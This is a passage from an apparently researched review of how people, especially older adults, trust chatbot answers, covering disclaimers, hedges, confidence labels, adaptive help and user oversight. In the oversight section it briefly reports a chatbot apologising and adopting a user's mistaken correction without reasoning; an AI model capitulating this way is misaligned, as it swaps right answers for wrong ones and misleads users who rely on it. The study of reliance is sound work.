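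A plausible explanation is that some people found it harder to keep their own reasons in mind while reading five arguments against them. People who find reasoning tiring may also rely more on arguments that are already written out. But the overall result was right at the threshold of significance (p = 0.05) and appeared in only one of two dilemmas, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. The study needs to be repeated, preferably with questions that have right answers.

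If this holds up, the people at risk would be those with lower memory scores, not older people as a whole. Anyone who used age as a stand-in for memory would worry needlessly about many 80-year-olds with good memories and overlook younger people who struggle with long answers.

### Health, and who sees a doctor afterwards

Poor health gives people more reason to ask a chatbot and more to lose from a wrong answer, so its effects could easily be mistaken for those of age. The 2025 Michigan poll found that people over 50 in fair or poor physical health were less likely to say they trusted AI information than those in better health. Fewer were interested in using AI in their daily lives (29% against 36%), and more doubted that they could recognise incorrect AI information (57% against 49%).

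KFF asked whether people saw a doctor or other health professional after asking AI about their physical health. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked AI in the past year, and 21% had asked and then not followed up with a professional. So nearly six in ten of the young adults who asked did not follow up, compared with about four in ten users of all ages.

Younger people who used AI for health were more likely than older users to go without seeing a doctor, but many of them had no doctor available, so this does not necessarily show that they trusted AI too much. Among under-30s who used AI for health, 38% gave the lack of a regular doctor or an available appointment as a major reason for using it, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. In the United States, nearly everyone over 65 has public health insurance through Medicare, which makes a second opinion easier to get.

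Following up with a doctor is also only a rough sign of careful checking. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mild cold does not need a doctor, and someone who sees one may never mention the chatbot's advice. KFF relied on people's own accounts and did not know whether the AI's advice was right.

### What older people want from an explanation

In several recent studies, older people have said what would make them trust an assistant's answers. In *Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 70 Americans aged 60 to 83 illustrated scenes in which a fictional voice assistant gave an older man a reminder or a warning and explained why. Half the participants heard a warm assistant, and the other half heard a blunt one.

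Participants rated the warm Robin as more trustworthy (a median of 3.75 out of 5, compared with 3.35) and said they would rely on it more, but they did not think it was more intelligent. Their comments focused more on Robin's tone than on the facts in its explanations. One participant objected to the blunt version, asking, "who wants to be nagged by AI?" The advantage of warmth shrank in emergencies, when people seemed to care more about clarity.

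A larger version of the study, *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), had 140 participants with an average age of 66 and looked more closely at the evidence Robin gave. Robin might remind Arthur to take out the rubbish because he had once said he liked to do it on Thursday mornings, or because a sensor showed the bin was full. Participants slightly preferred explanations based on sensors, with trust 0.10 points higher out of 5 and stated reliance 0.17 points higher.

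The ratings don't capture a practical difference between the two kinds of evidence. Arthur can check that the bin is full by looking at it, but to check what he told Robin last month, he has to rely on his own memory or on Robin's. An explanation that points to something visible in the room is therefore easier to check than a friendly reference to an old conversation.

These studies can't show that older people are especially susceptible to warmth, because no younger people took part. Warmth also swayed Yazan and colleagues' participants, who were aged 19 to 78. Robin was never wrong, so participants had no errors to catch. They also made no decisions themselves, but rated what happened to Arthur.

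Other older people have asked for sources. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Cognitive Gap*, ran a 90-minute workshop in an American retirement community, where residents learned how language models work and tried a chatbot that answered questions about local events. Of the 25 people who completed the surveys, 14 were 80 or older. After the workshop, respondents' understanding of why the chatbot gave its answers rose by nearly one point on a five-point scale. Their general trust in AI rose less, and that change was not significant.

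Several residents said they would not rely on an answer unless they could check where it came from, with requests such as "Show me the sources." They were happy to ask about activities and repairs, but not about medical or financial matters. Chen and colleagues describe this as a shift from blind trust to informed reliance, which goes further than their evidence. The workshop had no comparison group, nobody tested whether residents accepted wrong answers, and there is little sign that residents trusted the chatbot blindly at the start. The group was also unusually well educated, with 18 of the 25 holding a master's degree or a doctorate.

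Nobody has logged whether these residents would open the sources they asked for. The older the residents were, the less usable they found the chatbot, and they complained about double-clicking and scrolling. Some, such as those with arthritis, might leave a link unopened because opening it is physically difficult, whether or not they trust the answer.

### Answers without links

Speaking to an assistant avoids much of that difficulty for people with failing eyesight or stiff fingers, but it makes answers harder to check. A spoken answer has no link to open. The listener can't look back at a number or compare two sentences side by side, so they have to remember the answer long enough to check it.

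This could affect many older people. In the 2025 Michigan poll, 51% of Americans over 50 had used a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri in the past year, and 80% of those users said it helped them live safely and independently at home. But only 1% of regular chatbot users in Enock and Margetts's survey mainly used voice replies.

Earlier voice assistants mostly handled simple commands. Companies are now building language models into the same products, so a speaker that has for years reliably reminded someone to take a pill may start answering questions about the pill's side effects. If trust carries over from one task to another, as it did in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, a good record with reminders could raise trust in medical answers. No one appears to have tested this in older people's homes.

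Some products show a transcript on a screen, as the scenes with Robin did, and the chatbot in the retirement community had a button that read its written answers aloud. Both keep a record that the user or a visiting relative can check later. An assistant could also name its source aloud, so that the listener would at least have something to look up or ask a pharmacist about.

### What age predicts

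Most people over 65 do not use chatbots, although the share who do has nearly doubled in a year and a half. Age is a much weaker predictor of how much a person trusts a chatbot's answers. How often they use one predicts trust better, but frequent use does not show that the trust is deserved.

Age alone is almost no help in predicting whether someone will accept a wrong answer from a chatbot. The medication study suggests that older people may be worse at noticing failures, but it is two decades old and tested a much simpler machine. The trolley experiment suggests that they may be easier to persuade, but it had no wrong answers. Older people may turn out to trust chatbots too much for some tasks and too little for others.

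To separate the effects of age from those of experience with chatbots, researchers would need to compare older people who use chatbots every day and younger people who have barely tried them, as well as the more usual groups of older beginners and younger regular users. They would give all four groups the same right and wrong answers, including some on subjects the older participants know well, and record which answers people accepted and which they checked. Testing memory and asking about health would help separate the effects of these other aspects of age. Repeating the test with the same people a year later would show whether the older beginners had become more like the older regular users, which a one-time survey cannot show.

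## Interface signals and warnings

Many designs are meant to help users of any age decide when to doubt an answer. Some chatbots carry a standing note that they can make mistakes, or begin an answer with "I'm not sure, but...". Researchers have also tried coloured words, confidence labels and enforced pauses. These designs often reduce overreliance. But people may accept fewer wrong answers because they accept fewer answers overall, so a fair test must also count the right answers they reject.

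### Warier, or better at telling

Suppose people accept 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The provider shows one group a warning and another group a signal related to whether the answer is right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Criterion (c) | Mistakes per 100 answers if 50 are wrong | Mistakes per 100 answers if 10 are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
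| No cue | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 35 | 15 |
| Warning | 80% | 43% | 1.02 | −0.33 | 31.5 | 22.3 |
| Signal | 88% | 35% | 1.56 | −0.39 | 23.5 | 14.3 |

The warning cuts overreliance by 17 percentage points but barely changes d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. People become stricter about all answers and reject twice as many right ones. The signal makes them about as strict as the warning does, but their extra doubt is mostly about wrong answers, so their acceptance of right answers drops by only two points.

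The last two columns show why experiments can make warnings look more useful than they are. Researchers often make half the answers wrong so that they have enough errors to study, and at that rate the warning reduces total mistakes. When only ten answers in 100 are wrong, the warning adds about seven mistakes. In this example, it reduces mistakes overall only if the chatbot is wrong more than 37% of the time.

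If the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, the warning makes people reject about 29 additional right answers for each additional wrong one. The signal makes them reject about four. Either trade-off may be acceptable for a drug dose, but neither is for the year a film came out. People also lose fewer right answers if doubt leads them to look the answer up instead of discarding it, since checking would confirm most of the right ones.

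### The line at the bottom of the screen

A standing disclaimer appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help readers tell which are wrong. It could still help someone who thinks chatbots don't make mistakes, but few people seem to think that. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 11% found its results very trustworthy.

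Respondents also marked the words they liked and disliked in sample notices. They disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred guidance to check the results. This is a reason to rewrite the notices, but it doesn't show that people would check more if the wording changed. Google, which writes such notices itself, ran the survey with the research arm of the Ad Council, an American non-profit that makes public service advertising.

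Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how a disclaimer affects behaviour. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school entrance test and two photographs of jars, and asked how many chickpeas were in one jar and how many jellybeans were in the other. Participants answered each question, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. The advice appeared plain, with a disclaimer, with its uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that left the reader to work out the recommended answer.

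The three altered versions reduced overreliance, but they generally also led people to reject good advice they would otherwise have taken. By the test above, they were mostly warnings. The disclaimer was a partial exception because it made people better at choosing between the advice and their own judgement, but only on the logic questions.

A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to test an answer to it. A reader made suspicious by the disclaimer can reread the argument and find the flaw, but looking at a jar for longer won't show how many jellybeans are hidden in the middle. If this is right, a warning can help people tell right answers from wrong ones when it prompts them to go back to something they can test the answer against. Someone who has just read a wrong pension age has nothing on the screen to check it against and would have to look elsewhere. This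 experiment can't show whether a disclaimer makes people do that, because Bo and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a search engine wouldn't answer.

Participants were also poor judges of their own decisions. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they made the right choice.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Doubt expressed in the answer itself can vary from one answer to the next, so it could signal which answers are less reliable. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this kind of hedging with 404 Americans. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictitious AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. In one of these groups, half the AI's answers began with a first-person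 hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but...".

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but these were not statistically significant.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the researchers' averages for right and wrong AI answers.

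| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

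In the first-person group, a hedge made people stricter but did not change d′, as expected from a random cue. In the impersonal group, d′ fell somewhat.

Oddly, the first-person group did better than the group without hedges even on answers without a hedge. An occasional "I'm not sure" may have reminded people to check answers in general. The first-person group reported reading the linked sources for more of their answers (85.5% against 74.7%) and searching the web for more of them (27.0% against 19.1%), though neither difference was significant. The split between right and wrong answers was exploratory, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

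The same averages give a rough estimate of how the placement of hedges could affect d′. If the AI hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and people reacted to each hedge as they did in the experiment, d′ would be about 1.5 with first-person hedges and 1.6 with impersonal ones. If it hedged only its right answers, d′ would be about 1.1 with first-person hedges and 0.5 with impersonal ones. The impersonal wording looked weaker in the published comparison between groups, but on these figures good placement would raise its d′ more than it would for first-person wording, and bad placement would lower it more.

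Real chatbots do not yet place their hedges well. In the *Humanity's First Exam* tests, even the models that hedged most did so in only 39% of their failed cases. If a model hedged that share of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, first-person hedges would raise d′ only from 1.26 to about 1.34, because most wrong answers would still have no hedge.

People nevertheless assume that an AI hedges for a reason. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to find or work out an answer. A few suspected other reasons, including one who wrote that the AI hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". A user who sees a hedge as legal caution has little reason to check the answer.

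First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). A company that judges its chatbot by how many users return therefore has a reason to leave out hedges, even accurate ones.

Hedges may help mainly by getting people to open sources. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park in which six participants viewed the source of 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. With so few participants, the result is only a reason to run a larger study.

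### Colours, labels and percentages

Confidence highlighting marks the words to which a language model assigned the lowest probability, usually with a background colour. The model builds an answer piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, so obtaining these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. But a word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to the truth. In "the museum opened in 1889", the model may have given "opened" a low probability because "was founded" would have fit just as well, and given a wrong date a high probability.

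In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting changed reliance the least of the three designs and gave people a worse opinion of the advice. In Li and Aral's experiment with Google's summaries, highlighting lowered trust, as a warning would, whether it indicated high or low confidence.

A label for the whole answer is easier to read. Warren, Eser and colleagues tested labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot. Each participant saw a screenshot of one exchange, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug called labetalol. The answer was either right or wrong, and depending on the group, it carried a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, icons of sources, icons with a sentence such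 as "Plant experts agree", or nothing extra.

The wrong answers contained serious errors. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high. Participants still rated the wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.78 for the right ones.

High-confidence cues raised accuracy ratings by only 0.15 points over low-confidence cues, and by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. The researchers attached the cues without regard to correctness, so this result alone doesn't show that labels are useless, but it can be used to estimate the effect of accurate ones. The cue and the answer's correctness each moved ratings by about 0.15 points, so labels that always matched the truth would separate right and wrong answers by about 0.3 points. That is a third of a standard deviation, or a d′ of roughly 0.3, so people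 would still barely tell them apart. Labels that were always wrong would cancel the little ability people had to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The study measured how people rated a screenshot, not whether they relied on the answer, and someone about to take a pill might pay more attention to a low-confidence label. The differences between designs were all small, and several designs did no better than having no indicator. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the design no longer affected their trust, which fell by 1.42 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one.

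The effect may be weak partly because people disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already done the checking, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

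Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any design. The interviewees were all 29 or younger, so the interviews can't show how older adults would read percentages.

### Making people stop and think

Another approach tries to make the user think harder without adding information about the answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with "cognitive forcing functions", small obstacles between seeing the AI's advice and accepting it. Srinivasan and Thomason report that such obstacles reduced overreliance.

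Srinivasan and Thomason tested ten-second delays in an experiment with 30 problems. When participants' trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, they had to wait ten seconds before giving their final answer. This reduced their mistakes about whether to follow the advice. When trust was below 5, other participants saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice arrived. The AI was not doing any extra thinking, and the message helped little.

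The participants had some knowledge to draw on during the pause. They were graduates answering school science questions with two options each, and they got 67% right unaided. A ten-second wait after an answer about an unfamiliar tax form gives the user time but no knowledge to check the answer with. The guidance without a stated answer in Bo and colleagues' experiment has a similar limit. It made people better at sticking to their own answer when the advice was bad, although they took much longer, but it can't help in this way when someone turns to a chatbot without an answer of their own.

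Even the way an answer is phrased can make people pause. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 community health workers in rural India mock-ups of chatbot advice, half of it wrong, and asked whether they would follow it. The same advice appeared in a neutral voice, as what most local colleagues do, as a story about a named colleague, or as a guideline from the health department.

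| Voice, on routine questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 0.8 |
| Most colleagues | 86.7% | 57.1% | 0.9 |
| A colleague's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | −0.6 |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 2.6 |

The design in the last row did far better than any other in this section, but the result rests on very few answers, since 9.1% is one acceptance out of 11. The pattern was similar on harder questions, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. On these, the workers accepted 100% of the wrong advice presented as a colleague's story and 7.1% of the wrong advice presented in the department's voice.

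The workers said that the stiffness of the official voice made them compare the advice with their training rather than simply obey it. "I knew the right answer already," one explained, but the official style made her slow down and notice the mistake. The workers averaged 15 years in the job, and a member of the public without their training might well defer to the same voice. Putting a ministry's name on a chatbot's wrong advice deceives users, whatever the effect on d′.

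The workers also disliked the health department's voice, although it served them best. They chose it in 11 of 61 paired comparisons, and chose the colleague's story in 53 of 61. A developer who picked a design by asking users would therefore have picked the colleague's story, which led the workers to accept nearly all the wrong advice.

### Help that changes with the user's trust

The designs so far, except for Srinivasan and Thomason's two ten-second delays, treat suspicious and trusting users alike, even though a warning may make suspicious users reject even more right answers. Srinivasan and Thomason mainly proposed also adapting the AI's explanations to the user's trust. When trust was below 5, the AI added reasons in favour of its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong.

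Adaptive help can improve people's decisions by reducing the mistakes caused by swings in their criterion, even if they never get better at judging a single answer. A user might have a constant d′ of 1 but a criterion that swings with their mood, from −1 on trusting days to +1 on suspicious ones. Over equal numbers of both, they would accept 62% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones, which looks like a d′ of only 0.6. With their criterion held at zero, they would accept 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, which gives the full d′ of 1.

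In trials with a simulated assistant, showing reasons for its answers when users' trust was low reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, and showing counter-arguments when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. The participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. A further test on the science questions used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group.

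| When trust was very low or very high | Ordinary help | Adaptive help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice rejected (trust below 5) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted (trust above 8) | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Across both kinds of moment, the gap between acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice grew from about 17 percentage points to 32. Some of this increase may have occurred because a counter-argument was a real sign that the model's answers were inconsistent. The researchers had the model answer each question ten times, and a trusting user saw a counter-argument only if at least one of the ten attempts had reached the other answer.

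This design would be hard to use at home because it relied on participants rating their trust after every problem, which people won't do when asking a chatbot about recipes. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of the interaction. The best estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the participants' own ratings, and none of the methods was good at detecting very high or very low trust. If the system mistook a suspicious user for a trusting one, it would give them more reasons for doubt.

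A provider could also misuse the design. The half that wins over doubters is useful to any company that wants people to use its product more, whether or not the answers deserve trust. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using it to manipulate people.

### Labels with nothing behind them

Few trials of warnings or signals have focused on older people. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, ran one with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over, with an average age of about 68. Only 40% had ever used an AI chatbot. Everyone saw screenshots of two answers, one about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep and tiredness. For half the participants, each answer also had source labels underneath and a short note. The note said the answer might be incomplete or might not suit the reader, and recommended checking authoritative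 sources or asking a professional.

| Measure | Plain screen | Labels and note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened the "source information" panel | 27% | 42% |
| Understanding of the answer (0–8) | 6.32 | 6.33 |

Intention to verify rose significantly (p < 0.001). The change in intention to rely was not significant (p = 0.13), and neither was the difference in opening the panel (p = 0.07), the only behaviour the trial recorded. The added text did not make the answers harder to understand or more tiring to read, which designers may worry about when adding text to an older person's screen.

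About a third of the participants had help from a relative or an interviewer, and the interviewers could see which version was on the screen. Among the 134 who completed the survey alone, the effect on intention to verify was smaller and no longer significant (0.22 points, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.46).

Both answers were sound, so the trial can't show whether the labels and note help anyone reject a wrong one. Yu and colleagues report improved "trust calibration", but they measure it as intention to rely minus intention to verify, without considering the accuracy of the answers. By the test in this section, the labels and note together could be a pure warning.

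The labels read "authoritative source A", "authoritative source B" and "public service information source". They named no organisation and linked to no page, and opening the panel revealed only a brief neutral text. The researchers kept the labels generic to avoid implying that anyone had verified the answer. It is encouraging that such a simple addition can make older people plan to check answers. It is also worrying that the effect didn't depend on the sources existing, because a careless or dishonest provider could put the same labels under an invented answer.

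The note probably kept trust down in this trial, since perceived trustworthiness fell slightly, but the trial tested the labels and the note only together. Without the note, the labels might raise trust, as references did in Li and Aral's experiment even when some of them were invalid. A person who intends to check and opens "authoritative source A" may feel that they have checked, although nothing in the panel could have exposed an error.

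### How often a flag has to be right

A signal can help only if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which is hard when errors are rare. Suppose someone asks about 1,000 questions in a year and gets 20 wrong answers. The table compares a disclaimer with two hypothetical flags for doubtful answers. Each flag catches 70% of the errors.

| Cue | Times it appears in a year | Times the answer is wrong | Wrong answers without it |
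| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclaimer under every answer | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Flag that also marks 10% of right answers | 112 | 14 | 6 |
| Flag that also marks 1% of right answers | 24 | 14 | 6 |

The answer is right seven out of eight times the first flag appears, even though the flag sounds accurate. When the second flag appears, the answer is wrong more often than not. That could justify calling a pharmacist nearly every time, or about twice a month. Both flags leave six errors unmarked, and users might learn to treat unmarked answers as safe and so accept those errors more readily than they would have without any flags.

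One way to build such a flag is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. Srinivasan and Thomason found that this gave better-calibrated confidence than asking the model how sure it was. The method can't catch an error that the model makes every time, and such errors were common in the *Humanity's First Exam* tests. Kim and colleagues' review of research up to early 2024 found that language models were often overconfident. Models have changed a great deal since, so a provider would need to measure overconfidence again for each model and subject.

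A cue is also unlikely to help people who don't notice it. In the Chinese trial, 75% of those shown the source labels reported noticing a source prompt, though there was little else on the screen.

### After the hundredth warning

No trial in this section followed people beyond a single session, so we can't tell from them whether a cue still works after months of daily use. The nearest evidence comes from Srinivasan and Thomason, who found that counter-arguments shown on every problem helped less than those shown only when trust was high. With an overconfident assistant, trusting participants who saw counter-arguments every time did worse than those who saw none. The researchers suggest that people examine a counter-argument less closely when one always appears. Participants worked through at most 30 problems, a number that a regular user could pass in a fortnight.

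People can stop responding to a warning because they have seen it so often that they no longer notice it, or because they have learned that it is usually a false alarm. Making warnings rarer and more accurate should slow both processes. But most chatbot users don't find out which answers were wrong, so they can't tell a correct warning from a false alarm. When they ignore a warning and see no consequence, they conclude that it didn't matter.

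A flag could provide some of the missing feedback by including the reason for it, such as a source passage that conflicts with the marked claim. The user could then see in a few seconds whether the flag was justified, and would have a reason to look at the next one.

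## Can everyday users oversee a chatbot?

A good flag or citation can help a person reject a wrong answer, but the chatbot may give the same answer to the next person who asks. If users oversaw the chatbot, the errors they found would also lead to corrections.

Suppose a retired teacher asks a chatbot when she can claim a benefit, doubts the reply and phones the benefits office, which gives her a different date. So far she has only checked the answer she received. If she reports the error and the provider confirms it and fixes the cause, she has also helped oversee the chatbot.

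### The argument for relying on users

No provider can have its staff read every answer, but nearly every answer has a user who reads it. The argument that users can therefore oversee chatbots depends on four premises:

1. Users can notice errors.
2. They have the time and a reason to look for them.
3. They can refuse a wrong answer or get it corrected.
4. Their reports change the system.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to test this argument. They define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to influence what it does. They say oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, which a person can do only if they meet four conditions. The last column of the table applies these conditions to someone using a chatbot at home.

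| Condition | What the person needs | An everyday user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | The ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects | Can ignore an answer, but has little influence over the chatbot |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | Often asks because they lack this knowledge |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action, carry it out and stay attentive | Usually has it, but may be tired, in pain or in a hurry |
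| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Wants a right answer, but may not think about other users |

Sterz and colleagues were writing about high-risk systems with a person assigned to supervise them, so applying their framework to everyday chatbot users goes beyond its original scope. They also treat effective oversight as a matter of degree. A user might oversee a chatbot's answers about recipes well enough but its answers about drug doses poorly.

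### Looking for problems on purpose

Most users don't look for errors, which might be why they miss them. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave 254 participants in the United States a tool for questioning a chatbot and asked them to investigate whether the chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants chose their own topics, mostly related to their everyday use, and flagged anything that concerned them. They held 551 conversations, or just over two each.

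Users often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy after looking for problems, whether or not they had found one. Those who began with a higher opinion of it were less likely to flag a problem.

The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the same project, reports that participants tended to look for obvious failures, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and could miss subtler bias. They also took a professional tone, a fast reply or citations as signs of reliability. They relied on trial and error rather than working through the system's possible weaknesses methodically, as professional testers do.

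Users also can't learn much about a chatbot's error rate from a session this short. A chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time will answer ten questions without an error 82% of the time, and one that is wrong 0.5% of the time will do so 95% of the time.

The rise in the ratings may have been reasonable, though. Someone who expected constant bias and found one doubtful answer in two conversations could sensibly think better of the chatbot. The ratings may also have risen because the conversation was pleasant rather than because of the probing. They measured perceived trustworthiness, so they can't show whether participants would have relied on the chatbot more.

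If trusting users report fewer problems, a provider will hear mostly from sceptics, and errors on subjects that trusting users ask about may go unreported for longer.

### Time and a reason to look

Pyae is more optimistic about users' willingness to check. In his survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, recruited from technology-oriented online communities, 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Pyae argues that checking has become a routine, like proofreading, that people can do without distrusting the chatbot. One respondent, who usually trusted the answers, added, "However, i always check the response."

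When asked which outputs they always verified, 68% of respondents chose facts and 52% chose numbers, so by their own account nearly half did not always check numbers. Most respondents were students, and nearly half worked or studied in computing, so the results may not apply to a retired person who uses a chatbot once a week.

The evidence that trust and checking are unrelated is also weaker than it first appears. Five respondents gave all ten statements the same rating, which suggests they weren't reading them. Excluding those five changed the correlation from 0.01 to −0.12. This is still not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a modest tendency for people who trust more to check less.

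Self-reports show what people think they should do more reliably than what they actually do. Yazan and colleagues found that many more people described themselves as selective checkers than their browsing logs showed. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 American and British users by a company that sells security products, found a similar gap within people's own answers. About 90% felt at least partly responsible for checking, yet 36% said they rarely or never checked responses that sounded confident.

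People have even less reason to report an error than to check for one. The retired teacher phoned the benefits office because she wanted her money. Once she had the right date, she had nothing to gain from reporting the error, although doing so might save many other people from a missed payment.

Sterz and colleagues describe a related role conflict, in which the person who uses a system to make decisions must also supervise it. A manager filling a vacancy may be a poor judge of whether the hiring software is fair, because challenging it gets in the way of hiring someone. Everyday users always face this conflict, because they want to finish a letter or book a train, and looking for errors slows them down.

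### Refusing an answer and correcting it

Users' strongest power is to refuse a chatbot's advice, for example by not taking a tablet it recommends. But refusing a wrong answer doesn't give them the right one, and it protects other people only if they tell someone about it.

In Pyae's survey, 74% of respondents felt comfortable telling a chatbot that it was wrong. This figure doesn't show how often people corrected a chatbot or whether their corrections were right. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their chatbots at 4.22 out of 5, but their sense of control over them at only 3.33.

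Satisfaction correlated more strongly with asking for a rewrite (0.48) than with checking (0.21). Satisfied users may therefore not be good overseers, because a wrong answer may read better after a rewrite and still be wrong.

A chatbot may also accept a correction too easily. One respondent found it suspicious when a chatbot apologised and followed the user's view "without proper logical reasoning". If the user is mistaken, the chatbot replaces a right answer with a wrong one and leaves the user more confident.

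Several respondents wanted the chatbot to retain their corrections so that it would not repeat its mistakes. Others saw a danger in this, since a chatbot that learns directly from users can also learn their misconceptions. A provider therefore has to confirm a correction before applying it to everyone.

### What happens to a report

Even if very few users report errors, the total number of reports could still be large. All the figures in the table are illustrative, including the assumption that one in 50 people who notice an error reports it.

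| Error | People who receive it | Share who notice | Expected reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong date for a public holiday | 10,000 | 50% | 100 |
| Outdated rule about a benefit | 10,000 | 5% | 10 |
| Missing warning about two medicines | 10,000 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Advice that is wrong for one person's situation | 1 | 5% | 0.001 |

User reports work best for common errors that are easy to spot. They work badly for a missing drug warning, which could do the most harm, and they will almost never reveal an error that affects only one person.

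The provider must also pick out the valid reports. If people reported 0.5% of wrong answers and 0.1% of right ones, a million answers with a 2% error rate would produce 100 reports of real errors and 980 mistaken complaints. Only about 9% of the reports would be valid. Sorting would be easier when many people reported the same answer, but a popular misconception would also lead many people to report a right answer.

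Some complaints never reach the provider in a usable form. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) studied problems that users of several chatbots described on the discussion site Reddit and found that unreliability was the most common complaint. A public post can warn other users, but it may not include the question or the full answer that an engineer would need to reproduce the error.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect far more responses, but they only record whether the user liked the answer. In the check of 50 real conversations described earlier, two users preferred the response with the most mistakes. A provider that trained its model on such ratings without checking the facts could make the model more pleasing and less accurate.

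Users also can't easily tell whether reporting an answer made any difference. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that seems to affect a system but doesn't, such as a broken stop button. A report button would be a pseudo-option if nobody acted on the reports, and it would look the same to users as a working one.

### Who gets the blame

Asking users to oversee a chatbot can make matters worse if they can't do it well. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that called for people to supervise government algorithms. He argues that these policies assume, without testing it, that people can do this effectively. As a result, he argues, the policies create a false sense of security, make faulty systems seem legitimate, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm.

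Green was writing about officials who use tools such as risk scores. The argument applies more strongly to chatbot users, who lack the officials' training and paid role. A provider can put "check important information" under every answer and later say that the user was told to check.

Sterz and colleagues' framework helps to decide when such blame is fair. Under it, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Someone who reads and understands a clear warning that a medicine is unsafe for them, then takes it anyway, may meet all three conditions. But a person who had no way of knowing that the answer was wrong lacks epistemic access, so the note under the answer doesn't make them responsible for the error.

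Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an organisation must show that people can supervise a system before relying on them to do so. A chatbot provider could do this by giving users answers it knows are wrong and measuring how many they catch. If users caught only one in ten, the provider could no longer treat their checking as a serious safeguard.

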